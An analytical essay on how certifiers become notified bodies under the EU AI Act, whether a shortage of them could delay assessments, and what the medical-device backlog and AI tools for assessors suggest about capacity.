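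The certifier next applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Under Article 29 (European Union, 2024), it can add documents from its designations under other laws. If it has no accreditation certificate, it must supply all the evidence the authority needs to verify its competence and monitor it later. Under *Article 28 Notifying authorities* (European Union, 2024), a member state can have its national accreditation body do this checking instead.

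If the certifier passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Article 30 Notification procedure* (European Union, 2024) requires the notification to specify the assessment activities and procedures and the types of AI system, and to include proof of competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it is not.

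The Commission then gives the new body an identification number, unless it already has one. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, a body has a single number even if it works under several EU laws. The four digits on the X-ray software's start screen will therefore be the same whether or not the body is designated under the AI Act, and users can confirm the designation only by checking the body's entry in NANDO.

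That entry will use the codes in European Union's *Annex XIV*, which the 2026 amendment added to the Act.

| Codes | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | The product laws in Section A of Annex I, one code for each |
| AIB | 3 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AIH | 8 | Technologies, such as machine learning on text, machine learning on images and video, and generative AI |

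The X-ray software falls under AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. The triage assistant has the same product code, AIP 0111, but falls under AIH 0301, for generative AI. A notified body with long experience of medical imaging might therefore have to turn the triage company away.

There are 112 possible pairs of codes (14 times 8), and some will have no notified body. A gap is harmless if nobody makes that kind of product, as may be true of expert systems for cable cars, but the maker of an unusual product could find no notified body for its system even if Europe has 50 of them. The last technology code, AIH 0401, covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. An authority can test a certifier's knowledge of the agents now on sale but not of technologies that do not exist yet.

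### How many bodies and authorities there are

The official count of notified bodies under the AI Act is in NANDO and can change with any new notification. A conference speaker quoted by RAPS (2025) said there were none in November 2025. A month earlier, RAPS had reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB has an interest in the matter because its members would benefit from quicker designation, but legislators also gave slow national preparations as one reason for postponing the rules.

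A certifier cannot become a notified body until its country has a notifying authority, which member states had to set up by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps an unofficial list, counted nine states that had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority as of 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had neither.

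The number may well have risen since. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed its law six days before the count. But an authority set up by law may still lack staff who can assess a certifier's knowledge of machine learning.

A provider in a country without an authority can go to a notified body elsewhere in the Union, but a certifier must apply to the authority in its own country. Two of the larger medical notified bodies, TÜV SÜD and GMED, are based in Germany and France, which were both in the middle group in June.

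### Relief in the 2026 amendment

The amendment makes designation easier for certifiers that work on products. A certifier can submit a single application under both a product law and the AI Act and go through one assessment, but only if the product law provides for this. Existing notified bodies can use the same route. One AI Act designation then covers every Section A law for which the body is designated. The European Parliament and Council also made the authority for the product law responsible for the single application, unless the member state names another. A German notified body for medical devices might therefore be able to apply even before Germany has an AI authority.

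In the interim, product bodies can assess AI without an AI Act designation only if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. It is unclear how many meet this condition, because an authority that approved a body for hip implants in 2020 may never have checked whether its staff could examine a neural network.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The interim power begins |
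| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to biometrics and other Annex III uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for product bodies to apply for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products |

According to a recital, the interim power lasts 18 months, until late January 2028, so it would end six months before any product needs an AI Act assessment. Article 43(3) itself sets no end date and only requires the bodies to apply by 28 January. Since a recital cannot override an article, a body that has applied can probably continue while its authority considers the application, but a cautious provider would want this confirmed before signing a contract.

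The interim power is more useful than it looks from the dates, because providers have to start early. If an assessment takes 18 months, a company that wants its certificate by 2 August 2028 must begin in February 2027, when there may be few or no designated bodies.

Biometric providers have an earlier deadline, and they cannot rely on the interim power because no product law covers their systems. In December 2026, certifiers have less than a year left to obtain designations and complete the first assessments. Systems already on sale can stay on the market if they are unchanged, so a shortage of notified bodies would mainly block new ones.

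Certifiers also have a commercial reason to stay out of biometrics. A certifier that spends a year preparing for this work might lose most of its clients once complete standards let them assess their own systems.

### What happened with medical devices

The EU went through something similar with its current medical devices law, which entered into force in 2017. Notified bodies needed new designations, and manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. The table combines Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The figures for applications and certificates are running totals and cover only Team-NB's members, who made up 16 of the 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 41 of the 52 in 2025.

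| Year | Designated bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

In July 2022 the industry association MedTech Europe (2022) reported that more than 85% of the over 500,000 devices certified under the old rules still lacked new certificates. Getting a certificate took 13 to 18 months, twice as long as before. More than half of the companies that answered its survey planned to sell fewer products. In November, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire.

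Legislators responded by extending deadlines. They had already moved the law's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 they let most older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, instead of May 2024. They also extended the deadlines for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, in 2022 and again in 2024.

The latest figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all the notified bodies for the Commission. On 28 February 2026 there were 53, of which 52 could assess medical devices and 19 in vitro diagnostics. Manufacturers had submitted about 32,000 applications under the medical devices law, and the bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. Some applications were refused or withdrawn, and one application can lead to several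 certificates, so the difference of about 14,000 does not measure how many applications are still pending.

Assessments are still slow. The survey asked each body how long it takes from signing a contract to issuing a new certificate.

| Time | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
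| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

A manufacturer also has to wait for the contract. The wait was less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than six months for 1,325 files.

A lack of assessors does not explain all of this time. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. In an earlier round of the survey, with data up to December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that manufacturers had asked 31 of the 52 bodies to postpone audits. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming their clients, but their reasons for refusing applications also suggest that a shortage of assessors is not the only problem. They cited a lack of their own resources 30 times and an application outside their scope 156 times. These figures would not include manufacturers whom a body discouraged over the telephone.

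The backlog has probably started to shrink. Between February 2025 and February 2026, notified bodies issued about 5,800 certificates and received about 4,400 applications, although some changed how they count. By December 2025, 17 of the 19 notified bodies for in vitro diagnostics were accepting new clients.

But the bodies' output may have stopped growing. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the running total of certificates doubled in 2024 and rose by only 45% in 2025. Team-NB's members issued about 5,600 certificates during 2024 and 5,200 during 2025, so their yearly output fell slightly. The 53 bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessment staff at the end of 2025, just 0.2% more than six months earlier.

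The year's certificates for devices and diagnostics come to about 1.4 for each of these staff. Their workload is larger than this, because they also carry out surveillance audits and examine changes to certified products.

### A queue in numbers

Suppose providers submit 300 applications a year to the six bodies, which can together assess 180. The queue grows by 120 a year, so after two years 240 applications are waiting. The bodies need 16 months to clear them, and a new applicant waits that long before its assessment starts.

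If the bodies then raise their capacity to 300 files a year, the queue stops growing, but the 240 waiting files remain and each new applicant waits almost ten months. To clear the queue in two years, the bodies would have to complete 420 files a year, more than twice their original capacity. After that they would need to complete only 300 a year, and more than a quarter of the assessors would have no work. A certifier that foresees this may prefer to keep a waiting list rather than hire people it will have to dismiss.

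According to Team-NB, its members received about 3,000 applications in 2021 and issued about 700 certificates.

### Whether AI will cause a bottleneck

The number of files gives no reason to expect a general bottleneck. Outside regulated products, only biometric providers need a notified body, and many of them may not need one for long. Most of the other affected systems belong to products that already go to a notified body, so the AI Act adds work to existing files and creates few new ones.

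I roughly estimate that the AI Act might add less than 2% to notified bodies' work on medical devices. Nobody has a complete count of medical AI in Europe, but the American list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in June 2026. If Europe had as many, and each were assessed every five years, notified bodies would review about 320 a year, or some 6% of the certificates they issued in the latest year. If the AI Act made each review a third longer, the extra work would equal about 110 ordinary reviews a year.

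The supply of specialists looks tighter. If each of the 320 files takes a machine learning specialist 20 days, the work comes to 6,400 days a year, or 32 people working 200 days each. Europe can surely find 32 people, but the 52 medical bodies would need 104 if each wants two specialists so that one can cover for the other. They would need still more if one person cannot judge both X-ray software and a language model.

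These specialists are hard to hire. Team-NB (2022) reported that notified bodies were already competing with manufacturers and consultancies for people with medical device experience. For machine learning experts, they also compete with technology companies. The consultancy ban makes it harder to share an expert with industry, since someone who advises AI companies two days a week may not be able to assess AI systems on the other three.

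A shortage is therefore most likely in fields where certifiers have to start from nothing, such as biometrics, and for the less common technology codes. Makers of ordinary diagnostic software have more reason to worry about delay. An assessment already takes 13 to 18 months, and it could take longer if the file has to wait for the one person at the notified body who understands the model.

Deadlines could temporarily increase the need for specialists. If half of the 1,614 devices needed a review in the year before August 2028, the reviews would require about 80 full-time specialists instead of 32. The exemption for products already on sale makes such a rush less likely, but it also leaves many of them without an AI Act assessment.

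### Training and shared tests

The obvious remedy is to train the assessors that notified bodies already have. Someone who has reviewed medical software for ten years knows how to read a test report and question a company, and could learn about data leakage or model drift in a few months. But training also has to cover what the law requires. A speaker quoted in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* hoped that the coming standards would provide the clarity needed to train people and perform assessments correctly. If notified bodies wait for the last standard, they will begin training shortly before the work arrives. They could teach statistics and machine learning now, since neither depends on how the standards are worded.

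A notified body can also buy in expertise. Citeline's *Are Notified Bodies AI-Ready?* reports that BSI partnered with Citadel AI, a Japanese company, to assess complex AI in medical devices. This is quicker than training its own staff, but BSI must still employ people who can tell whether its partner's work is any good. If several notified bodies rely on the same few companies, adding more bodies will add less capacity than it seems to.

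Shared test facilities would avoid much duplication. If each of the 52 medical notified bodies collected its own 384 X-rays of collapsed lungs to test X-ray software, they would need almost 20,000 in total. One laboratory could keep a few thousand and run the tests for everyone, although each new medical task would need its own collection.

### AI tools for assessors

Notified bodies have begun to use AI. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, describes a panel in Lisbon in May 2026 at which Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD presented his organisation's internal system. The system was trained on files that manufacturers had volunteered, and it checks whether a file is complete, compares passages for consistency, and recognises references to standards and guidance. GMED built an online application portal first and is now considering where to add AI. It is also discussing how to review manufacturers'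 data without moving the data out of the manufacturers' systems.

Completeness checks are a sensible first use of AI because so many files arrive incomplete. A company that learns of a missing test report within an hour can send it the same day, whereas an assessor might not notice the gap for weeks. But the checks may save assessors only a little time. If checking completeness takes a fifth of their time and AI halves that, each file still needs 90% as much work as before. The six bodies could then assess 200 files a year instead of 180, but with 300 applications arriving annually, the queue would still grow by 100 a year.

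Larger time savings would have to come from the examination itself. Software can recount 500 test results or compare two patient lists in seconds, and AI could write the necessary code for each new file format. AI could also make the assessment more thorough by reading every engineering record at the X-ray company, where a human auditor would read only a sample.

AI can also create work. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the Lisbon panel, said he could tell that some auditors had started using it because their questions were more polished and there were more of them. If an auditor sends 80 questions instead of 30, the manufacturer has to answer them, perhaps with AI, and the auditor then has to read the answers.

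Vollebregt and Fischer both insisted that people must make the decisions. Vollebregt's legal argument was that the rules require qualified people and have no procedure for qualifying a model. Fischer wanted decisions to rest on the actual documents, not on an AI summary. There is also a technical reason for caution, because if the X-ray company writes its file with the same language model the notified body uses to check it, both may overlook the same mistake. An assessor can test the tool by planting known errors in old files and counting how many it finds.

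Speakers discussed the subject again on 5 and 6 November 2026 at RAPS's AI in Regulatory Conference in Barcelona. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* covers a panel on how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at another session warned against relying too heavily on AI. RAPS's *AI in regulatory* reports advice to match the checks on such tools to the risk and to keep checking them for as long as they are used. For a notified body, that could mean light checks on a tool that searches for missing pages and much stricter checks on one that reports whether test patients also appear in the training data.

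### More time or fewer checks

Legislators have used postponement more than any other remedy. The 2026 amendment gave biometric providers another 16 months and providers of AI in products another 12. The extra time helps if certifiers use it to get designated and hire people, but not if everyone waits for the new deadline.

To discourage manufacturers from waiting, the 2023 extension for medical devices gave them extra time only if they had applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024. This condition prompted manufacturers to apply, but it also concentrated their applications in a short period. Between February and June 2024, the running total rose by more than 5,500, the largest increase between any two of the Commission's surveys.

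The AI amendment sets a January 2028 deadline for product bodies to apply for designation, half a year before the rules for products start. It sets no deadline for providers to apply to a notified body. An earlier deadline for the bodies, followed by staggered deadlines for the providers, would have spread the work more evenly.

Legislators can also free up assessors' time by requiring fewer checks. According to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the Commission's proposed reform of the medical devices law would do this and would largely abolish unannounced audits. After the PIP case, that seems the wrong check to give up. It would be better to cut repeated paperwork, for example by letting ten companies that use the same language model refer to one shared file about it.
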